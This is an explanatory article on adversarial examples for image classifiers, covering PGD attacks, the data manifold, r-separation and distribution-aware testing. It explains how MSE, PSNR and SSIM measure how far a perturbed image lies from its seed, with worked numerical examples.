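# Keeping adversarial examples close to natural images with MSE, PSNR and SSIM

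## Adversarial examples, seeds and the distribution of natural images

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network name the wrong object in a photograph. Researchers have known of the effect for more than a decade but have not eliminated it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures, but 0% once an attacker may alter each picture slightly. Networks trained to resist such changes do better (one of the strongest in the same comparison reaches 71%), but the changes that still defeat them do not fool people.

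Engineers also search for adversarial examples for their own classifiers, to find and repair weaknesses. For this, they want images that the classifier could receive in real use. One way to steer the search towards such images with little computation is to add a formula that rates how similar an altered image is to the original. The usual choices are mean squared error (MSE), peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM).

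### Seeds, perturbations and the prediction loss

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The scores are usually probabilities, so they add up to one, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. A grey image is a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes, contains colour images 32 pixels square, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

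The search starts from a seed, a natural image that the classifier labels correctly. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and its seed. A norm ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance of the seed, and most work measures that distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L-infinity norm). A ball of radius 8 contains every image in which no value differs from the seed's by more than 8 levels. Salvatore and colleagues use this radius, written as 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, and call it the most common choice for CIFAR-10.

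The radius is mainly there to keep the true label from changing. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) defines an adversarial example in two ways. The first requires that the altered image lie within a set distance of the seed and that the classifier get it wrong. The second replaces the distance limit with a requirement that the true label stay the same. This is closer to what people mean, but checking it requires a person to look at every image. The norm ball is a substitute for that check, and it is safe only while its radius is small compared with the gap between differently labelled images in the dataset.

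To measure how near an image is to fooling the classifier, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, use the prediction loss, J:

J = (highest score among the wrong labels) − (score of the true label)

Suppose a classifier sorts tiny pictures of handwritten digits into "1", "7" and "4". The seed is a 3×3 greyscale image of a vertical stroke, and its true label is "1". The pixel values in its top row are 20, 210 and 25. The scores here are invented.

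| Image | Top row | Score for "1" | Score for "7" | Score for "4" | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20, 210, 25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Changed by up to 4 levels | 24, 206, 29 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Changed by up to 8 levels | 28, 202, 33 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 | +0.09 |

Slightly brighter top corners raise the score for "7", though no person would read the stroke as a seven. The loss J crosses zero between the second and third images, so the third is an adversarial example. The size of J matters as well as its sign. At +0.09 the classifier is only narrowly wrong, while at +0.8 it would be nearly certain of the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues expect the stronger examples to be more useful for retraining the model.

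### The usual search

Most methods for finding adversarial examples look for the image in the norm ball with the highest loss. With x for the seed, δ for the perturbation and ε for the radius of the ball, the problem is:

maximise J(x + δ) over all δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Many attacks replace J with the classifier's training loss, typically the cross-entropy, which grows as the score of the true label shrinks. The structure of the search stays the same.

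Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to run the attack. The gradient contains one number per pixel value, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little. PGD moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. If a step takes a value outside the norm ball, the projection sets it back to the edge. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. In the example above, with a step of 2 levels and a radius of 8, the top left pixel might go from 20 to 22, 24, 26 and 28, and then stay at 28 as long as the gradient points upwards. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full radius.

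The loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found that the peaks lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. A single seed can therefore have many quite different adversarial examples around it, and a tester can choose among them on grounds other than the loss, such as realism.

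When an attack finds no adversarial example, a stronger attack might still find one, so researchers who want a dependable robustness figure now tend to run several attacks together. A common choice is AutoAttack, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four complementary attacks with no parameters to tune. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is still only an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness.

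PGD needs the gradient, and computing it requires access to the inside of the network, called white-box access. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study such attacks. With black-box access, the searcher can submit images and read the outputs, either the full scores or just the predicted label, but knows little or nothing else. The searcher must then work by trial and error, or build examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. A team testing its own model can usually compute the gradients, but it may still prefer a black-box method because the classifier came from a supplier or because the quantity it wants to maximise includes a term with no usable gradient.

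### Where natural images lie

The norm ball limits only how far each pixel value may move. Around a CIFAR-10 picture, with a radius of 8, each of the 3,072 values can take 17 settings, which gives roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images (somewhat fewer if parts of the picture are almost black or white). Nearly all of them are the seed with faint random noise added. A small minority are pictures a camera might have taken, for instance of the same scene in slightly different light. Describing this difference requires the idea of a distribution.

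A probability distribution over images describes how likely each possible image is to appear in a given setting, so a traffic camera and a hospital scanner have different distributions. Nobody can write one down exactly, but researchers can train a network to estimate it. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) did this in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, using greyscale 64×64 versions of the photographs in ImageNet, a large and varied collection. They estimate that about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible images at that size are ImageNet-like, so setting pixels at random would practically never produce one.

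Under their model, a more probable image is not necessarily more realistic. Among real photographs, those of small objects on blank backgrounds were the most probable and those full of dense texture the least, with a ratio of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ between the extremes. A plain grey rectangle scored at the very top. A tester who only maximised probability would drift towards blank pictures, so the useful comparison is between versions of the same picture.

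Researchers usually picture natural images as lying near a manifold in the space of all pixel grids. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved set, like the surface of a globe, on which one can move in only a few independent directions from any point. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a simple case that can be described completely. Its images show a square, an ellipse or a heart on a 64×64 grid, and each shape varies only in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Each image has 4,096 pixel values, but once the shape is known, those four properties are enough to specify it. All the hearts together therefore form a four-dimensional sheet in a 4,096-dimensional space.

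Nobody has such a list of factors for photographs, so the argument is indirect. Natural images have other natural images close to them. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) gives the example of two frames from a film of a dog walking in a park, which differ little in their pixels and both look real, while many other images at the same distance do not look real. The sheet must also be curved, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is generally not a natural image, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes.

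Measurements also suggest that natural images lie on a set with far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of well-known datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. The method works because the number of neighbours within a given distance of a point grows faster with that distance when the set has more dimensions. They got 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures hold 150,528 pixel values each, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10. As a check, they ran the method on artificial dog pictures from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

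A single thin sheet is too simple a picture of natural images. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets lie on several disconnected pieces with different dimensions. In a model by Guth and colleagues, some images have neighbourhoods of few dimensions, while around others, mostly the densely textured ones, nearly every small change leads to another plausible image. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) assumes that real images concentrate near a manifold, not exactly on it. Being "off the manifold" is therefore a matter of degree, and it probably means more for a clean line drawing than for a photograph of gravel.

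### What a tester wants from the search

PGD does not take any of this into account, and its adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so they knew the manifold by construction. They ran PGD on a classifier of these letters and looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the seed itself, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold, in a direction in which no real letter varies. They got the same result for handwritten characters, using a rougher estimate of the manifold.

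These are clean characters on plain backgrounds, where any speckle is unnatural, and the radius was large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect may be weaker for photographs. Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on or close to the manifold by varying the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. One was a handwritten 8 without its tail, and another was a pullover without its collar. These were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, so a search guided only by the loss is unlikely to find them.

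This hardly matters to an attacker, since any image that fools the system will do. A tester has a limited budget and wants to find the failures that could occur in use and repair them, usually by retraining the model on the examples found. Huang and colleagues argue that existing methods waste much of this budget on images that the system will almost never encounter. They want the search to account for both which kinds of picture are common and which versions of a given picture are plausible. Borji would object that the focus on small changes is itself contrived, because mistakes on visibly altered images matter just as much and may be more frequent. That is a fair complaint about robustness research as a whole, but the tester's narrower problem remains, because some images within the norm ball are still far more plausible than others.

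There is no list of the plausible images near a seed, so Huang and colleagues use an image-quality score instead and have the search favor adversarial examples that score well against their seed. MSE, PSNR and SSIM are quick to compute and need no training data. However, they only compare an image with its seed, so they contain no information about what other natural images look like. Huang and colleagues offer them only as indicators of the true distribution inside the ball around the seed, and it remains a question whether such simple scores can keep the search among realistic images.

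## Why a test image should stay close to its seed, and what closeness leaves out

Testers limit how far a test image can be from its seed to keep the true label from changing, restrict failures to images the system could meet in use, save the testing budget, and hide the change from anyone who looks at the picture. Huang and colleagues appeal to all four reasons. These reasons call for quite different limits, but a single radius has to serve them all.

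### Four reasons for closeness

How far an image can move from its seed before its true label changes depends on the direction. Borji points out that erasing a few important edges can change what people see while moving the image only a small distance in pixel values, whereas a slight rotation that people hardly notice moves it a large distance. Slightly perturbed images are also not regular members of the dataset, so the data alone don't define their true labels. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore assumes a ground-truth classifier that labels these images too, with an extra label for inputs that show nothing relevant.

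If the aim is to find failures that could occur in use, the limit should be on how unlikely a test image is, and distance from the seed is a poor measure of that. Cameras move, the light changes and lenses get dirty, and any of these can alter pixel values by far more than 8 levels. A faint speckle that fools one particular network stays closer to the seed, but it would have to arise by chance across thousands of pixels at once.

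A photograph of a stop sign taken at dusk may differ from one taken at noon by 60 levels in most pixels. Anyone would see the difference, but the label is still correct and such pictures are common on real roads. Adding 3 levels of carefully chosen speckle to the noon photograph also leaves the label correct, and nobody would notice the change, but a camera is very unlikely to produce that image.

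Whether a change to an image is visible has little to do with whether a failure could occur. An attacker may want to avoid notice, but Borji doubts that this matters much even for attacks, because nobody checks the millions of images that a face-verification system handles, and adding a checker would defeat the system's purpose. Testers don't need to hide their changes. Visible speckle is still a useful warning that an image is unrealistic, which is mostly how Huang and colleagues treat it, but realistic changes, such as a shift to dusk, can be visible too.

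A strict limit on distance from the seed reduces the time wasted on images that never occur, but it also leaves fewer adversarial examples to find, so the search needs more attempts. Huang and colleagues also observe that larger perturbations are more likely to produce a high prediction loss. A team short of computing time might therefore reasonably choose a looser limit than a team concerned with keeping labels correct.

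### r-separation and the choice of radius

Huang and colleagues let the label set the radius. Their method, hierarchical distribution-aware (HDA) testing, relies on a property called r-separation, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, defined and measured. A dataset is r-separated if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart:

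dist(x, x′) ≥ 2r whenever x and x′ have different labels

With this spacing, balls of radius r around two images from different classes can touch but not overlap. Yang and colleagues used this property to prove that a classifier can be robust without giving up accuracy. One such classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. A seed is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and still more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

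They then measured the spacing in real datasets by finding, for each training image, the closest training image with a different label. They used the L-infinity distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table compares the smallest distance they found with the radii in HDA testing.

| Dataset | Contents | Radius in HDA testing | Smallest gap between classes | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
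| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.10 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 0.08 | – | – |
| SVHN | house numbers | 0.03 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 0.03 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| CelebA | faces | 0.05 | – | – |

A radius of 0.03 is nearly 8 levels out of 255, and 0.1 is about 25. Huang and colleagues say all five radii are based on r-separation. Yet for the three datasets with a measured gap, the radius is well below half the gap and matches what Yang and colleagues list as typical for attacks on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gap alone would allow a radius more than three times as large.

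The smaller radii are sensible because r-separation concerns only the images in the dataset, not the other images in a ball. At half the MNIST gap, a search could dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.63 and paint a new stroke at 0.37 on the black background, leaving a picture between two digits that a person might well label differently. The nearest-class rule would keep the original label, but it only compares pixel distances, so the proof does not show that the true label is constant throughout the ball. Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the constraint guarantees this. At a radius of 0.1, the new stroke could be no brighter than 0.1, so the risk of changing the true label is small.

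The gap also depends on which images are in the dataset. SVHN's training set contains one picture twice with different labels, which makes the smallest gap zero. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 only after removing that pair and one very noisy image, three of the 73,257 examples. They note that their theorem concerns every image a class could contain, while their measurements cover only a sample. Adding images can shrink the smallest gap but not widen it.

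### The global and local distributions

The radius says nothing about which seeds to use or which images in the ball to prefer. To handle these two choices separately, Huang and colleagues split the distribution of inputs into two parts. The global distribution describes how common different combinations of features are, after a network has compressed the images. The local distribution describes how likely the different images in one region are, given that region. Together they make up the whole:

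p(x) = ∫ p_local(x | x ∈ η_z) · p_global(x ∈ η_z) dz

Here z is a set of features and η_z is the region of pixel space whose images have those features. If the regions do not overlap, this is the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Suppose 2% of the images reaching a system show a white truck in daylight, and one image accounts for a millionth of those. Its overall probability is 0.02 × 0.000001, or 2 in 100 million.

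To estimate the global part, Huang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image to a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. It keeps 8 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and 32 for a CelebA face. They treat each training image's numbers as a point in a smaller space, place a bell-shaped bump on each point, and add up the bumps. The height of the total at any point indicates how common the features represented there are. They rank possible seeds by this height multiplied by an indicator of how easily the classifier fails nearby, then search around the highest-ranked seeds.

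The local part determines how much each failure counts. Huang and colleagues define local robustness as the share of the ball's probability that falls on correctly labelled images. In a ball with only 1,000 images, 10 natural and 990 speckled, a classifier might mislabel 2 of the natural images and 50 of the speckled ones. Local robustness is then 94.8% if all the images are equally likely, but 80% if only the natural ones occur, with equal probability.

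The split is harder to apply than it looks, because the formula needs regions that together cover the whole space of images, while the search takes place in norm balls, which cover very little of it. A picture of the same white truck, slightly turned, may share all its features with the seed but lie outside the ball, so the search misses it unless another seed is close to it.

Eight numbers may also be too few to represent a photograph. Pope and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 has 13 to 26 dimensions, so the compressed version probably loses some natural variation. Huang and colleagues checked their compression by clustering the compressed images and comparing the clusters with the true classes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, MNIST scored 0.565 but CIFAR-10 only 0.105. The global distribution is probably a better guide to typical digits than to typical photographs.

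### Near the seed but off the manifold

Even a very small ball consists almost entirely of images that leave the data manifold. Suppose that natural images with 3,072 pixel values lie near a 30-dimensional surface. Close to the seed the surface is almost flat, so any perturbation has one part along it and another part perpendicular to it. A random perturbation favours no direction, so on average its squared length divides equally among all 3,072 dimensions. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, use this argument to work out what to expect from chance. Here the share along the surface is:

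30 / 3,072 ≈ 0.98%

The part along the surface is therefore about a tenth as long as the whole perturbation, since √0.0098 ≈ 0.099.

The size of the perturbation doesn't change this share. If every pixel value goes up or down by 8 levels at random, the squared length is 3,072 × 64 = 196,608, and about 1,920 of that lies along the surface. With changes of 1 level, the figures are 3,072 and 30. The smaller perturbation leaves the image nearer the surface, which helps because real images themselves only lie near it, but the perturbation still points almost straight away from the surface.

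Penalising the MSE has the same limitation. The MSE is the squared length of the perturbation divided by the number of pixel values, so it is 64 in the first case and 1 in the second. Two perturbations of equal length have the same MSE, even if one runs along the surface and the other is perpendicular to it. Lowering the MSE therefore shortens the perturbation without making its direction any more natural.

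The reverse also happens: an image can stay natural and end up far from the seed. Take a 32×32 greyscale picture of a pale vertical bar, 8 pixels wide, with a value of 200 on a background of 40. Moving the bar two pixels to the right changes two columns on its left side and two on its right, each by 160 levels. The MSE is:

(4 / 32) × 160² = 3,200

The shifted bar's MSE is 50 times that of the 8-level speckle, although the shifted bar is the one a camera could produce. Its largest pixel change is 20 times the usual radius of 8. Photographs have softer edges than this bar, so shifting one would usually produce a smaller MSE, but still a far larger one than faint noise would.

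### Whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

Adversarial perturbations are not random, so a search might still find the few directions that run along the surface. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether it does.

Stutz and colleagues found that PGD's examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, but a random perturbation would do much the same, because their letter images have 784 pixel values and, once the font is fixed, only a few ways to vary. Shamir and colleagues made the more informative comparison, between adversarial and random perturbations. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. A higher ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation.

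| Dataset | Ratio expected by chance | Ratio for PGD | Share of the effect on the scores from the part along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

The adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than chance only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they were much less perpendicular than chance. Shamir and colleagues emphasize the last column more, which they interpret as evidence that networks mainly use directions off the manifold. But the part of the perturbation along the manifold is also short. On CIFAR-10 it accounts for about 3% of the squared length and 4% of the effect, roughly as expected for any perturbation that follows the gradient.

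They also ran PGD with its steps confined to the approximate manifold. On CIFAR-10, this produced adversarial examples about six times as far from the seed as unrestricted PGD did. Confining the steps to directions off the manifold increased the distance by only 1%. Their explanation is that training draws the boundary between classes close to the whole manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into it around the training images, so a tiny step perpendicular to the manifold is enough to cross the boundary. The measurements also fit the simpler explanation that most nearby adversarial examples are off the manifold because most directions lead off it.

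The best-known argument that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold uses artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The spheres are the manifold, so its shape is known exactly. One network was trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers ran PGD on this network and moved the point back to its own sphere after every step, so that it stayed on the manifold and kept its true label, and they still found errors. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

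The reason lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Almost all of such a sphere's surface is close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. Even if all the errors form a single small cap around one pole, the cap reaches nearly to the equator and so comes close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, the average distance d to the nearest error is at most roughly:

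d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With an error rate of 1% and 500 dimensions, the distance is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. In the experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

In follow-up work on the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect classifier for them, even under attack, from a modest amount of training data. A small error rate forces errors to be close, but a classifier need not make any errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a classifier that uses only some of the coordinates. An attacker can shrink those coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones just enough to keep the point on the outer sphere, yet the classifier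 then places it on the inner one.

The theorem probably doesn't explain much about images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing about 1% of MNIST images that was, on average, 6.59 away from the others. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be so close. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real image classes are too concentrated in small parts of the space for theorems of this kind to apply. Vulnerability still increased with resolution. On one of the paper's datasets, the average MSE of successful perturbations fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. A tester who applies an MSE limit chosen for small images to large ones may therefore be allowing much stronger attacks.

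Stutz and colleagues argue that an error on the manifold is an ordinary test error, since the image could have come from the data. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five classifiers at each size, and attacked each one with and without restricting the attack to the manifold. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attacks fell together, but the success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed. Training on the on-manifold examples also made classifiers more accurate on new images, especially for the artificial letters, where the manifold was known exactly. The benefit was smaller for handwritten characters and disappeared for Fashion-MNIST, where a generator could only approximate the manifold.

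However, an image's correct label can change even if the image stays on the manifold. A path along the manifold can lead from a handwritten 5 to a 6, and Stutz and colleagues had to use a separate generator for each class to prevent this. Newer searches inside generative models may face a similar problem. In *NatADiff* (2025), the generated images cluster between the true class and the intended wrong one when plotted by a network's features.

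Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, dispute the idea that errors are harder to find on the manifold. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network labelled 5.4% of images correctly under PGD and 3.4% under a search through a generator's inputs. A network trained on PGD's examples labelled 50.2% and 8.5% correctly. The second result matters to a tester because it suggests that repairing one kind of failure leaves the other largely in place. The experiment is weaker evidence of how common the two kinds are, because the generator search had no limit on pixel distance, and PGD was the more successful attack on normally trained networks for MNIST and ImageNet.

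Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the distance limit. Accuracy fell to 12% when they allowed changes only in the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, and to 22% with the 500 directions of least variation. But 500 is far more than any estimate of CIFAR-10's dimension, so many of these examples would count as off the manifold under a stricter definition. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also separates directions by how much the data vary along them, and attributes vulnerability to classes that are hard to tell apart on the manifold. Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly each group defines the manifold.

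Measurements from 2026 mostly support the view that adversarial examples are plentiful off the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class. The resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of a class spread over about 10. A second method gave at least 500 dimensions for the generated images and about 20 for the real ones. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" with high confidence fill nearly the whole space, then every photograph of a dog is close to some of these images, hardly any of which look like cats. Across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions were harder to fool.

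*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Adversarial inputs shifted CLIP's internal representations into directions that are rare for ordinary images. This result covers only the representations, and an image can look natural even when its representation is unusual.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked at how many separate directions lead to an error. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and it usually stayed small in random directions between the ones they had found. This contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. The changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth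 direction for a normally trained network, and at around the twentieth for one trained to resist attacks. If the manifold has at most 26 dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimated, 50 perpendicular directions cannot all run along it, so many of the perturbed images must look unchanged to a person yet be unlike anything a camera would record.

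## Computing MSE, PSNR and SSIM for a perturbed image

MSE, PSNR and SSIM each compare two images of the same size, here the seed x and the altered image x′, and return a single number. MSE and PSNR depend only on the perturbation. SSIM also depends on which part of the picture the perturbation falls in, so two perturbations with the same MSE can have very different SSIM scores.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

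The mean squared error is the average of the squared pixel changes:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixel values, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the i-th values of the two images. Identical images have an MSE of 0. Squaring the differences gives large changes more weight. In a patch of 100 grey pixels, changing one pixel by 80 levels gives an MSE of 64, the same as changing all 100 by 8. For a given total amount of change, the MSE is lowest when every pixel changes by the same amount.

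PSNR restates the MSE in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L, the range of possible pixel values, is 255 for 8-bit images and 1 for images rescaled to between 0 and 1. An MSE of 64 on 8-bit images gives a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(255² / 64), or about 30.1 dB. Halving the MSE adds about 3 dB, and halving every pixel change adds about 6 dB.

The formula can also be written as 20 log₁₀ L − 10 log₁₀ MSE. For a fixed pixel range, the first term is constant, so PSNR always falls as MSE rises. Wang and Bovik (2009) note in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different ranges but otherwise adds nothing to the MSE. When the range is fixed, reporting both therefore gives no more evidence of quality than reporting one.

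The norm ball already guarantees a minimum PSNR. If no pixel value moves by more than r, no squared change exceeds r², and neither does their average:

PSNR ≥ 20 log₁₀(L / r)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum PSNR is 30.5 dB for a radius of 0.03 and 20 dB for a radius of 0.1. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the full radius, so its images have exactly the minimum PSNR unless some pixels were already close to black or white. Noise drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r has an average squared change of r²/3, so its PSNR is 4.8 dB above the minimum. A PSNR of 35 dB at a radius of 0.03 is therefore unimpressive, because random noise reaches it too.

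### The structural similarity index

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene. SSIM compares a small window of one image with the same window of the other, in three respects:

brightness: l = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure: s = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

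In these formulas, μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two windows, and σ and σ′ are their standard deviations. The covariance, cov, is positive when the two windows tend to be bright and dark in the same places. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero.

The general formula raises l, c and s to chosen powers and multiplies them. Wang and colleagues set all three powers to 1 and C₃ to C₂/2, which simplifies the product:

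SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2 cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

"Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity" sets C₁ to (0.01L)² and C₂ to (0.03L)², and calls the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary". For 8-bit images, L is 255, so C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5. The window slides across the image, and the overall score is the average over all positions. This score equals 1 only if the two images are identical.

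Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, rewrite the two factors in a form that makes them easier to interpret:

first factor = 1 − (μ − μ′)² / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

second factor = 1 − var(δ) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

Here var(δ) is the variance of the perturbation within the window. The two numerators, (μ − μ′)² and var(δ), add up to the window's MSE. SSIM splits this squared error into a shift in brightness and a change in pattern, then divides the first by the window's squared brightness and the second by its squared contrast. So SSIM is high when the perturbation is small relative to the window's brightness and contrast.

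### Three changes with the same MSE

Three patches of an 8-bit image can each be changed so that the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. If the noise in the second and third patches is randomly +8 or −8 at each pixel, all three changes lie within an L∞ ball of radius 8.

The first change adds 8 to every pixel of a patch with a mean of 128. The mean rises to 136 and the pattern stays the same, so the second factor is 1:

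SSIM = (2 × 128 × 136 + 6.5) / (128² + 136² + 6.5) = 34,822.5 / 34,886.5 ≈ 0.998

The second change adds noise with a variance of 64 to a textured patch with a variance of 400. The noise is unrelated to the texture and leaves the mean unchanged, so the first factor is 1. The variance rises to 464, while the covariance stays at 400:

SSIM = (2 × 400 + 58.5) / (400 + 464 + 58.5) = 858.5 / 922.5 ≈ 0.931

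The third change adds the same noise to a nearly flat patch, such as clear sky, with a variance of 4:

SSIM = (2 × 4 + 58.5) / (4 + 68 + 58.5) = 66.5 / 130.5 ≈ 0.510

In each case SSIM falls by 64 divided by the denominator, which is 34,886.5 for the brighter patch, 922.5 for the textured one and 130.5 for the flat one. The ratio between the last two losses is larger for fainter noise. The loss is then roughly var(δ) / (2σ² + C₂), so the same noise lowers SSIM about 13 times as much in the flat patch as in the textured one.

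A search that maximises SSIM will therefore tend to change overall brightness or add noise where the image is already detailed. Brightness changes are useful for testing because cameras do record the same scene in different light. Noise in detailed areas is harder to see, but a camera is no more likely to produce it.

Photographs with the same MSE can also differ widely in SSIM. Wang and colleagues altered a picture of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.990 for a shift in brightness and 0.917 for stretched contrast, but 0.775 for scattered black and white dots, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression. They then fixed the MSE at 2,500 and used the gradient of SSIM to search for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM. Starting from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, they reached a high of 0.93 and a low of −0.54. The high-scoring image kept the local structure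 of the picture, while the low-scoring one reversed its contrast in places.

Wang and Bovik argue that judging images by MSE assumes that the arrangement of the pixels, the relation between the error and the picture, and the signs of the errors are all irrelevant, and that all pixels matter equally. They tested the assumption about signs by adding a constant to every pixel of a photograph in one version and randomly adding or subtracting it in another. The MSE was 400 both times, but SSIM was 0.982 for the first version and 0.403 for the second, which looked far worse. To test whether the relation between the error and the picture matters, they added the same error image to two different photographs. The MSE was 254 for both, but SSIM was 0.931 where the error matched the picture's own pattern and 0.653 where it did not.

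Adversarial examples with nearly the same PSNR can also look very different. Hameed and György compared two attacks on a handwritten 3. The PSNR calculated from their reported distances is 20.3 dB for one result and 20.4 dB for the other. The first, with an SSIM of 0.39, was nearly unrecognisable, while the second, with an SSIM of 0.58, was easy to read. Any image in a norm ball of radius 0.1 has a PSNR of at least 20 dB. Both results meet that minimum, but each had at least one pixel that changed by almost the whole range from black to white, so a PSNR above 20 dB does not guarantee that an image is inside the ball.

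*Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) shows two versions of a picture that both have a PSNR of 19.46 dB, though one is visibly grainy and the other's noise is hidden in the detail. The paper recommends reading PSNR and SSIM together, because PSNR measures the total amount of noise and SSIM measures how well the noise fits the local pattern.

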